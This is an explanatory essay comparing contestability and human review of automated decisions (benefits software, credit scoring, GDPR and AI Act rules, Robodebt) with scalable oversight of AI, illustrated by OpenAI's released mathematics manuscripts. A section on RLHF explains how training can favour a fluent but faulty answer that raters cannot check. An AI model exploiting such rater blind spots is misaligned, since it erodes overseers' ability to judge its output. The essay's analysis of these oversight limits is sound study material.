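# Human Review of Automated Decisions and Scalable Oversight of Capable AI: A Comparison

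## Two problems called oversight

Human oversight of automated systems means having people check what a machine decides, recommends or produces, with some power to correct it. Researchers study it in two fields. In fairness and accountability, they study systems that make or shape decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit, a loan or bail, and how those people can get a wrong decision changed. In AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, they study how people can supervise a system whose output they cannot fully judge. Researchers in both fields write about keeping humans in charge of machines, and some believe they are working on the same problem.

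### A flagged claim and 722 manuscripts

The first case is invented. A benefits office runs software over its payment records every month, and the software flags a part-time cleaner as overpaid by £1,900. A caseworker opens the file and must confirm or reject the flag. She has about ten minutes, the payment history, the wages that employers reported, and a line on her screen that reads "high likelihood of overpayment". If she confirms, the office starts taking money out of the cleaner's next payment. But the employer reported one month's wages twice, and the cleaner owes nothing. In this field, the cleaner is called the decision subject, the person the decision is about, and the caseworker is called a reviewer.

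The second case is a real one. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was releasing new results from an internal model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the 722 manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and they fall into 372 families, each built around a main result with its consequences or alternative proofs. Many of the proofs are also written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors.

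Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised fourteen others. Accounts differ on who caught the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

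*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of results with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, or about 156 of the 372, and Infobae gave the same share at the end of November. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted on the release had not endorsed the findings when International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* appeared. There seems to be no public count of the manuscripts that independent mathematicians have read and accepted, only scattered individual reports. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in his own area, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that seven looked relevant to him and only one had a formal verification.

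A Lean certificate shows only that a formal statement follows by valid steps. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement is the problem mathematicians had in mind, and Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had done that for the batch as of 10 October. A similar question has already arisen over a proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI had published a month earlier, separately from the 722. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge which found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does capture a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

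The cases differ most in what the checker knows. The caseworker is short of time, but she can understand everything in the file and could ring the employer to find the duplicate entry. The cleaner knows more than the caseworker or the software because she knows which weeks she worked. Mathematicians reading the manuscripts are often in a worse position. Melissa Lee of Monash University, writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), described a senior colleague who could not make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that the release's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, had simplified his own work, but he was unsure whether anyone understood it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relayed his remarks in late November, added that the proof was still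 unchecked. Checkers can also confirm a proof without understanding it deeply. OpenAI appointed an expert committee to check its later proof in mathematical physics, and the committee confirmed the result. HeadTopics' *OpenAI’s ‘shepherds’ affirm blockbuster physics result* reports that the committee used OpenAI's own model Astra to help digest the Lean code, and that its members admitted they lacked a deep understanding of the proof.

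The two errors also harm different people at different times. A wrong confirmation costs the cleaner her rent money within weeks. She will notice when the payment arrives short, and she then has a strong motive to complain and, in many legal systems, a right to appeal. A wrong proof harms nobody immediately, but it later harms whoever builds on it. The two dependent manuscripts are a small example. No particular person has a duty to read any particular manuscript, and OpenAI's list of summaries alone runs to about 40 pages. The benefits office therefore has a second checker in the claimant, who has private knowledge and a reason to use it, while the mathematics release has no equivalent.

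That advantage applies only to mistakes that hurt the claimant. If the software misses a real overpayment, the claimant is the only person who could point it out and has a strong reason not to.

### Scores, loops and ratings

Software like the benefits office's is typically a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes. It gives each claim a score $s$, say between 0 and 1, and flags the claim if $s \geq t$, where $t$ is a threshold that people choose. A lower threshold misses fewer overpayments but wrongly flags more claims. Suppose the office has 10,000 claims, of which 200 are really overpaid (all these figures are invented). At a threshold of 0.7, the software flags 500 claims, 150 of them rightly, so it misses 50 overpayments and 70% of its flags are false. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags 1,200 claims, 180 of them rightly, so it misses only 20 overpayments but 85% of its flags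 are false. So a score of 0.7 need not mean a 70% chance of overpayment, even if the wording on the caseworker's screen suggests it does. And because she sees only flagged claims, even her most careful review cannot catch the overpayments the software misses.

If the flag alone triggers the deduction, the decision is automated. If the caseworker decides and the flag is one piece of information, the software provides decision support. People describe the arrangements in between as having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". A human in the loop must act before the system's output takes effect, as the caseworker must. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and steps in when something goes wrong, as a pilot does with the autopilot engaged.

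These labels describe a person's position in a process but give little indication of whether that person exercises any judgment. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point to systems that include a person as a formality and are designed to leave no room for a different answer. A caseworker who has a quota of fifty files a day, and who must justify each rejection in writing but not each confirmation, is formally in the loop, but the office's decisions may in practice be automated.

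To find out whether a checker helps, a researcher needs ground truth, an independently established correct answer to compare with the checker's verdict. Ground truth exists for the cleaner's claim, or somebody could construct it from payslips and bank records at some expense, but an open problem in mathematics has none. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, about the release, and its response described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". The model was acting as a judge, the alignment field's term for a person or weaker model that evaluates a more capable model's output. Its verdict may have been right, but nobody can score it until someone has independently established whether the proof is correct.

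Human verdicts also go into the making of AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer has the model produce two answers, $A$ and $B$, to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a number $r$ such that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

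Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, while an answer $A$ whose reward is higher by 2 is preferred about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the original model to produce answers with high reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behavior.

This procedure optimises for the raters' approval. Suppose the raters compare two proofs, one of which has a sign error they cannot see. If they choose the faulty proof half the time, both proofs get the same reward, and training does not favour the correct one. If the faulty proof reads more smoothly and they choose it 60% of the time, training favours the faulty proof, however conscientious the raters are. Where a machine can check the answer, as Lean can for a formal proof, a developer can train on the result of that check instead. Most of what people want from AI systems cannot be checked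 this way, so alignment researchers look for ways to help raters judge more accurately, such as having two models argue against each other.

### Control and oversight

The caseworker's approval, the cleaner's appeal and the rater's choice are all called oversight. Manheim and Homewood argue that this usage is too loose to guide design or regulation, and they divide supervision into control and oversight. They start from management research on company boards, where control includes the capacity to start, constrain or stop an action, and oversight means watching what others do without doing it oneself. They apply this distinction to AI, where control is operational and takes place before or during the system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight either takes place afterward or belongs to policy and governance. It detects failures, remedies them, or creates incentives to avoid future ones.

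Because of that "or", some oversight happens before a system is released. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, counts as oversight under their scheme because it finds faults, which someone then needs a control to fix.

The table below classifies the practices from the two cases. The classifications of human approval, appeals, RLHF and formal verification come from Manheim and Homewood, and the others are based on their definitions.

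| Practice | Place on the scheme | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The caseworker approves a flag before any deduction | Control, during operation | Her rejection prevents the harm |
| The claimant appeals to a human | Oversight, remedial | The decision already exists, and the appeal can correct it |
| Raters' choices train a model (RLHF) | Control, before operation | Training limits what the model will later produce |
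| Raters' verdicts inform a decision on whether to release a model | Oversight, preventive | The verdicts find faults for someone else to act on |
| Lean checks a proof before publication | Control, before operation | A failed check can stop the release |
| OpenAI withdraws a published manuscript | Oversight, remedial | Readers already have the faulty version |

The two fields do not divide neatly into control and oversight. An appeal, the central device of the accountability literature, is oversight. Much of what alignment researchers call scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems that may outperform their overseers, is intended for training, so it would be control. But the caseworker's approval step is also control. A reviewer in a benefits office therefore exercises control, as does a rater whose choices train a model, while an appeal body in the same office exercises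 oversight.

Placement also depends on where one sets the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a production line with a human quality inspector. The inspector provides oversight with a remedy if the inspector and the production line are treated as separate systems, but is a human in the loop if they are treated as one. Manheim and Homewood leave this choice to management but insist that it has consequences. If the benefits office treats its software and caseworker as one system, a caseworker letting false flags through is a failure of the office's own control, and the office has to show that the two together get claims right, which the presence of a human does not show by itself.

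When nothing better is available, they suggest coverage × detection × remediation as a rough measure. This can be read as the share of mistakes that reach a checker, times the share of those that the checker recognises, times the share of those that someone then corrects. If the caseworker reviews every flag, recognises 40% of the false ones, and the office cancels 95% of the flags she rejects, the product is 0.38, and 62% of the false flags remain (again with invented figures). For missed overpayments, coverage is zero, so the product is also zero. Detection is the hard term, because nobody can estimate it without ground truth. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as necessary for any form of oversight to work.

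On this account, human review can miss a failure because the reviewer is fallible or because the reviewer lacks the understanding to find that type of failure. Further review helps only with fallibility. A second caseworker might well spot the duplicated wages that the first one overlooked, but a second mathematician adds very little if neither can follow the proof.

These reasons don't divide neatly between the two fields, although the fields' histories suggest that they do. Fairness and accountability research took shape in the 2010s, when computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists began examining the scores that courts, police forces, lenders and welfare agencies were using. Its main conference first met in 2018. The field took from administrative law the idea that officials owe people reasons and a hearing, and it could draw on decades of research into how pilots and plant operators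 lose track of the machines they are supposed to monitor. Alignment research grew out of machine learning and older worries about machines that pursue the wrong goal. The phrase "scalable oversight" dates from 2016, when a group of machine-learning researchers used it for tasks where checking the system's work takes too much time or money to do often. The current concern, that the checker might be unable to do it at all, became prominent as the models improved.

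But the two problems overlap. A caseworker who sees a score and no account of how the software reached it may also lack the understanding to find certain errors, however much time she has. And many of the mistakes in a stack of 722 manuscripts could be ordinary slips, such as sign errors, that a competent reader with a free month would catch. So whether the two fields share a problem or only a word is partly an empirical question. If they share a problem, findings about how caseworkers defer to a score should help us understand people who judge a model's arguments, and a technique that helps those people judge better should be worth trying in a benefits office. But a claimant is owed a correct decision and a way to get one, and it isn't obvious what would correspond to that in the supervision of a mathematics model.

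## Contestability: the right to have a decision reviewed and changed

A decision system is contestable if a decision subject can challenge a decision, have it reconsidered and, if it was wrong, have it changed. The cleaner whose employer reported one month's wages twice first needs notice that the office has decided against her. She also needs reasons she can check, such as a list of the wages on file, which would show her the repeated month. "High likelihood of overpayment" is too vague for her to answer. She needs a channel for her challenge that she can find and afford, and a reviewer with the power to cancel the debt. If the office has already taken money from her payments, she needs a remedy, which at a minimum means getting the money back.

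A failure at any of these points leaves the wrong decision in place. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five parts works for 80% of the wrongly assessed claimants who reach it. Then only $0.8^5$, or about 33%, get a remedy, although each part seems fairly reliable by itself.

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, found much the same sequence in 65 written submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The submissions agreed that people need to know about a decision, get an explanation and have a clear way to request a review. None gave any detail about how that should work, and they did not agree on who should run the review. Most came from universities and companies, so they are weak evidence of what people affected by the decisions want. For evidence from affected people, Lyons and colleagues cite Sarah Myers West's survey of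 519 social media users about content moderation. Of these, 230 had appealed, and many of them had trouble doing so. Platforms often gave no instructions for starting an appeal, and some users never got an answer.

In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts by automated means without adequately informing them. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber's systems had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours, and the authority said that software had also permanently deactivated some drivers with low ratings. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions. But a dispute process is of little use to a driver who doesn't know that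 software made the decision or what the decision was based on. Rijo (2026) reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that Uber had appealed. The events date from 2018 to 2022. The fine does not compensate the drivers, but some may join a class action that a Swiss digital-rights group is preparing.

### Changing the person, the record or the rule

People often use "recourse" and "contestation" as if they meant the same thing. The Australian consultation paper itself used "recourse mechanisms" to mean avenues for appeal. In computer science, recourse has a narrower meaning: a change that a decision subject can make to his or her own situation so that the system decides favourably next time. Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu gave it a mathematical form in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019). Let $x$ be the person's features,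 $f(x)$ the score and $t$ the threshold for approval. Recourse is the solution to

$$\min_{a \in A(x)} c(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + a) \geq t$$

where $a$ is a change to the features, $A(x)$ is the set of changes this person could actually make, and $c$ is what the change costs him or her. In words, it is the cheapest feasible change that flips the decision. The set $A(x)$ matters a good deal, because without it the answer might be to become ten years younger.

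Take a lender that scores applicants by

$$s = 2i - 3m$$

where $i$ is annual income in units of €10,000 and $m$ is the number of missed payments on record. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 5. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and one missed payment scores $6 - 3 = 3$, so the lender refuses her. If she earned €10,000 more, she would score $8 - 3 = 5$ and get the loan. She can't undo a payment she really missed, though she may be able to wait until it drops off her record. If these are her only options, recourse is whichever she finds cheaper.

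Now suppose she never missed a payment and the record is false. With the record corrected, she scores 6, so the lender should have approved her. When she shows this, she is contesting the decision. She corrects the lender's record without changing anything about herself.

Advice on recourse can do harm if nobody has checked the record first. If the applicant is told that €10,000 more would get her the loan, she might take a second job to make up for a missed payment that never happened. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano, whom Lyons and colleagues discuss, point out that recourse in the narrow sense assumes the original decision was correct, and they use "appeal" for cases where the data were faulty or incomplete.

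Correcting the record also doesn't guarantee a different outcome. An applicant with an income of €20,000 and the same false entry scores 1, and correcting the entry raises his score only to 4. He still doesn't get the loan, but the challenge was worth making because he now needs €5,000 more income to qualify instead of €20,000.

The applicant could also challenge the rule. Suppose she did miss the payment, but only because her bank's systems were down for two days. The record is accurate and the lender calculated her score correctly, but she objects that three points is too much to deduct for a lapse like hers. If the lender deducted only one point, she would score 5 and pass. Lyons and colleagues treat contestability as broader than either recourse or an appeal over faulty data. In the submissions they read, some respondents wanted people to be able to contest a system's design, including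 its training data and decision rules, although several doubted that individuals could do this in practice.

### Review afterwards or design beforehand

Scholars disagree about how much of this a review after the decision can deliver. The legal scholar Danielle Citron addressed the question early in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Under American law, an agency is expected to tell people why it is acting against them and hear their side, and to make new rules in public. Citron argued that software undermines both expectations, because a programmer who translates a benefits policy into code can change the policy without anyone voting on it or even noticing. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. A hearing officer who assumes that the computer has the rules right will not find such an error by checking a claimant's file against its output.

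Citron proposed remedies for both before and after a decision. For the hearing, she wanted audit trails that record the facts and rules behind each decision, and hearing officers who explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. She also wanted agencies to test their software, publish its code, and not automate policies that call for discretion.

Marco Almada emphasizes design more, in a proposal he calls "contestability by design". According to Lyons and colleagues, he regards it as preventative. A representative sample of the people a system will affect should take part in designing it, which should expose risks early and reduce the need for challenges later. The system should also give people information about the decision and a way to contest it, perhaps through the same interface that delivers the result.

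In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban defend an individual right to challenge automated decisions. They were responding to American proposals that tended to regulate AI only at the level of the system, through measures such as audits and impact assessments. They want an individual right as well, modelled on due process. They compare rights to contest by whether the law sets exact rules or loose standards, and by whether it provides only a procedure or also a substantive entitlement. American rules on disputed credit-card bills are fairly exact. The card company must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days and resolve it within 90. EU law also sets a deadline of one month, extendable to three, for an organisation to tell a person who contests an automated decision what it has done about the request. But the law does not specify how the organisation should carry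 out the review, as Lyons and colleagues point out. They quote earlier work in which Kaminski worried that a company whose interests differ from its users' may not provide an adequate process if the law leaves the details to the company.

Most respondents to the Australian consultation wanted decisions reviewed after they were made, through the channels that already exist for human decisions, such as internal review, an ombudsman, a regulator or a court. Several insisted on a human reviewer. Only a few considered building a way to challenge decisions into the system itself.

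Each approach seems to suit a different kind of error. No panel of claimants at the design stage could have predicted that one employer would report one month's wages twice, and even if the panel had asked for a check on duplicates, it could not have repaid the cleaner. Her challenge brings out a fact that only she and the employer know. A wrongly coded rule, by contrast, affects thousands of people in the same way, but each of them sees only one puzzling letter. Discrimination is even harder to detect from a single case, since an applicant cannot tell from her own refusal how the lender treats people unlike her. Some submissions also objected that it is unfair to make victims find an organisation's mistakes. That is a good reason to add audits and better design, but individual challenges are still needed, because an audit may establish that 4% of decisions are wrong without identifying the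 cleaner's as one of them.

### The law in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. Article 22 covers decisions that an organisation makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing them a social benefit. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

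If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it at least to let the person have a human intervene, give their side and challenge the decision. If it relies on a law instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards. A claimant's rights against a benefits office may therefore depend on which safeguards the national legislature wrote into the law.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data-protection authorities said in 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful, not a token gesture, so Article 22 still applies if a caseworker approves every flag without looking. The claimant then has a right under the GDPR to human intervention. If the caseworker examines each file properly, Article 22 does not apply, and the claimant has to use whatever appeal the ordinary law provides.

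The EU Court of Justice has widened the article's reach. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise a person could be left without protection, because the lender doesn't know how the agency computed the score and the agency claims to have decided nothing. It is less clear how far this reasoning extends to an office that computes its own scores and passes them to its own staff.

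The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned the explanation a person is owed for an automated decision. A mobile-phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month because of her credit score. Under the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit the information to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side. An Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and, Rijo reports, gave a credit agency four weeks to comply.

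The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. That is close to a statement of recourse and may be less useful for contestation. The applicant with the false missed payment needs to know that the lender has a missed payment on file. "You would have passed with €10,000 more" is true but leaves out the one fact she could dispute. The first half of the ruling, about which data the company used and how, would help her.

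Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is wider than the GDPR in that it covers decisions where a person makes the final decision, but narrower in that it provides neither a review nor a remedy. It applies to most types of high-risk AI system that the Act lists. When an organisation bases a decision on the output of such a system, anyone whom the decision significantly affects, and who believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, and its practical use depends on when the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect. Article 14 separately covers human oversight of those systems.

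The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by software alone without relying on a contract, legal authorisation or consent, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards apply whatever the organisation's legal basis for automating, so in that respect they are broader than those in Article 22(3).

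| Provision | Decisions it covers | Notice and reasons | Challenge and review | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with Articles 13 to 15 | Significant and solely automated | Existence of the automated decision, and meaningful information about its logic | Human intervention and a right to contest, where the organisation relies on contract or consent | Through regulators and courts, under other articles |
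| AI Act Article 86 | Significant and based on a listed high-risk system, even if a person decides | Explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | None in this article | None in this article |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | Significant and solely automated | Information about the decision | Representations, human intervention and a right to contest | Through the regulator and courts, under other provisions |

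The EU may also loosen Article 22. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, on 19 November 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on solely automated decisions, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, made a similar complaint. The EU's data-protection regulators were milder, asking for clarification so that the changes would be meaningful and legally sound (SCL, *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*).

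Part of the dispute is about whether it is "necessary" for a bank to let software decide on a loan if an employee could have decided instead. The Commission wanted to clarify that the availability of a human does not rule out automation. In March 2026, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomed a first compromise among member states that had dropped the change to Article 22. But the idea seems to have survived at least in the preamble. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May, contains a recital under which the fact that a human could also take the decision "does not prevent" an organisation from automating it. A recital guides how courts read a law but does not itself create rights or duties.

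The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* summarised the position the next day without mentioning Article 22. It added that talks with the European Parliament would start only once the Parliament had agreed its own position. At that point, Article 22 was still unchanged from the text adopted in 2016. The debate has mostly been about when an organisation may automate a decision, and much less about the right to contest the decision afterwards. If automation becomes easier to justify, more people will have to rely on that right.

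### A bad rule, correctly applied

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clear example of how individual challenges can fail to change a system. From 2015 to 2019, the government used annual income data from the tax office to look for people it had overpaid in benefits, but benefit entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight. When the income figures did not match and the person did not supply evidence such as payslips, the system divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

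Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that he earned nothing. The system spread his annual income of A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, so it treated him as if he had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. It then raised a debt against him for money he had been fully entitled to, even though its arithmetic and data were correct.

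Some people challenged these debts and won. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and he ruled the same way in later cases. The tribunal published decisions only from its upper tier, and the government did not appeal to that tier, so other recipients and their lawyers had no easy way to learn that the tribunal had rejected the method. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the averaging continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, that a debt calculated this way was not lawful. In 2021, the Federal Court put the unlawfully claimed debts at no less than A$1.76 billion, against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that.

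The people who won before Carney had all the parts of contestability. They knew about the debt, found a channel, and reached an independent reviewer who could set the decision aside and did so. One of the Australian submissions argued that without contestability, failing AI systems "can go undetected for long periods of time". Robodebt was still running during the consultation in April and May 2019, two years after a tribunal member had detected its central fault. The government had no duty, after losing a case, to check how many other debts rested on the same method. The royal commission that reported on the scheme in 2023 recommended that the tribunal publish lower-tier social security decisions on significant points of law. Publication would help, but the department's staff would still have to read the decisions and act on them.

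A reviewer inside an organisation is usually in a weaker position than Carney was. An employee handling complaints at the lender can correct a false missed payment but probably has no authority to change the three-point penalty. If the employee can review only whether the lender applied its rules correctly, the applicant whose bank had an outage must lose, and so must later applicants in the same situation.

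### Errors that nobody appeals

Most people who receive an unfavourable decision don't challenge it. Some of the best figures come from American health insurance, but people make many of the decisions there, so the figures are only a guide to automated ones. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, found that in 2023 patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals to approve a treatment in advance under Medicare Advantage, a set of private insurance plans for older and disabled people. Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed. In plans bought through the federal marketplace, people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims that year, and insurers reversed 44% of the denials that were appealed. In Britain, tribunals have in recent years found for the claimant in roughly two-thirds of hearings about Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit.

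Appeals overturned about 9.6% of all Medicare Advantage refusals ($0.117 \times 0.817$), and 88.3% of refusals were never appealed. The 81.7% reversal rate among appealed refusals cannot be assumed to hold for the rest, because people with strong cases and helpful doctors are more likely to appeal. A reversal may also reflect a document that was missing the first time. If every reversal is counted as a corrected mistake and every failed appeal as a sound refusal, the share of mistakes that appeals corrected ranges from just under 10%, if all the unappealed refusals were wrong, to 100%, if they were all right. The true share is presumably somewhere in between, and appeal statistics alone cannot narrow the range.

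To find the errors that appeals miss, somebody has to review the decisions that nobody appealed. Michigan's unemployment agency did this after using software to accuse claimants of fraud between 2013 and 2015. It reviewed 22,427 cases that the software had decided without human involvement and found no fraud in about 93% of them. Many of the people accused had not responded in time, in some cases because the notice went to an online account they had stopped using.

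People also have sensible reasons for not appealing. An appeal is worth making only if the amount at stake, multiplied by the chance of success, outweighs the money, time and worry involved. The cleaner stands to lose £1,900, so she would probably appeal even with a 50% chance of success. If software wrongly took £60 from each of 10,000 claimants, few would spend an afternoon and a bus fare on an appeal, and the office would keep up to £600,000 that it had no right to. Lyons and colleagues report proposals to spread the cost, including class actions and letting other bodies contest decisions on a person's behalf. Making appeals cheaper and easier also helps, but errors that cost each person very little will be dealt with only if someone else looks for them.

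### Decisions without a subject

Organisations make some decisions before anyone can identify the people affected. The benefits office described earlier could flag claims at a score of 0.7 or 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches 30 more real overpayments and wrongly flags 670 more claims. When the manager chooses 0.5, none of those 670 claimants has received a decision. Once the flags go out, each claimant can argue that their own claim was correct, but can't easily argue that the office should have accepted 30 more missed overpayments to spare the other 669. A reviewer of individual claims couldn't act on that argument anyway.

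Police patrols raise the same difficulty. If software sends officers to one district more often than another, residents of both may have a grievance, but no individual resident has a letter, a file or an outcome that could be reversed. In the Australian submissions, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner proposed letting people contest an algorithm that might affect them in the future, and Deakin University suggested that new institutions might be necessary for groups to contest how an organisation uses AI. Almada's participatory design fits these cases better than an appeal does, because the manager has to choose the threshold before anyone can complain about the result. Unlike an individual appeal, however, it raises the question of who speaks for the people affected.

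OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts have no decision subject even in this loose sense. Readers can report errors and OpenAI can withdraw a manuscript, but readers have no right to a reporting channel or a withdrawal.

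## Human oversight duties and meaningful human control

An appeal depends on a claimant noticing a mistake and challenging it, whereas a duty of human oversight requires the organisation to have someone watch the system and step in whether or not anybody complains. The caseworker in the benefits office has to protect everyone the software flags, including people who would never appeal, and she acts before any payment is reduced. How well this protects claimants depends on what the law expects her to be able to do and whether a person in her position can do it.

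### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets out such a duty for high-risk systems. These include software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, so the Act would cover the benefits office if it were in the EU. The Act divides this duty between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the provider's side of the duty as the law stood on 27 July 2026. Under paragraph 1, the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context in which it is used. The provider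 can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **Understand and monitor (a).** She must understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to spot anomalies. In the benefits office, she ought to know that 70% of flags are false at the threshold of 0.7.
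- **Remain aware of automation bias (b).** This is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. The Act names the bias but requires only that she can stay aware of it, which is much less than being able to resist it.
- **Interpret the output correctly (c).** A caseworker who reads a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance of overpayment is misinterpreting it.
- **Disregard or reverse it (d).** She must be able to decide, in any particular case, not to use the system or to override its output.
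- **Stop it (e).** She must be able to intervene or bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", through a stop button or something similar.

The last item suits a factory robot better than a benefits office. Applicants may go without money if the office halts software that approves new claims, whereas claimants keep receiving their usual money if the halted software only reclaims overpayments. A caseworker who can reject one flag also usually has no authority to suspend the whole monthly run.

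Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces from a street camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each would accept a false match 20% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would accept it 4% of the time. But two people comparing the same similar faces will often make the same mistake, so the real figure would probably be higher. EU or national lawmakers can lift the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate. Authorities probably want the technology most in these fields.

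The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. But it remains free to organise its own resources, and neither article sets a minimum time per case. Reviewing 500 flags a month takes about 83 hours of staff time at ten minutes a file, but just over four hours at thirty seconds a file. A court might one day hold that thirty seconds falls short of the "necessary support", but the text does not settle the question.

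Neither article expressly requires anyone to show that the overseer catches errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on Article 14, describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive empirical evaluations.

Johann Laux, who studies oversight law at Oxford, said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that an organisation can tick a box by handing its overseer two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, but would have to test the overseer afterwards to learn whether the instructions work. He would like researchers to evaluate every such policy before anyone relies on it, but accepts that this is slow and costly. For the benefits office, such a test might be manageable. The office would need to mix a little over ninety flags it already knew to be false into the caseworker's normal files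 to estimate a detection rate of around 40% to within ten percentage points.

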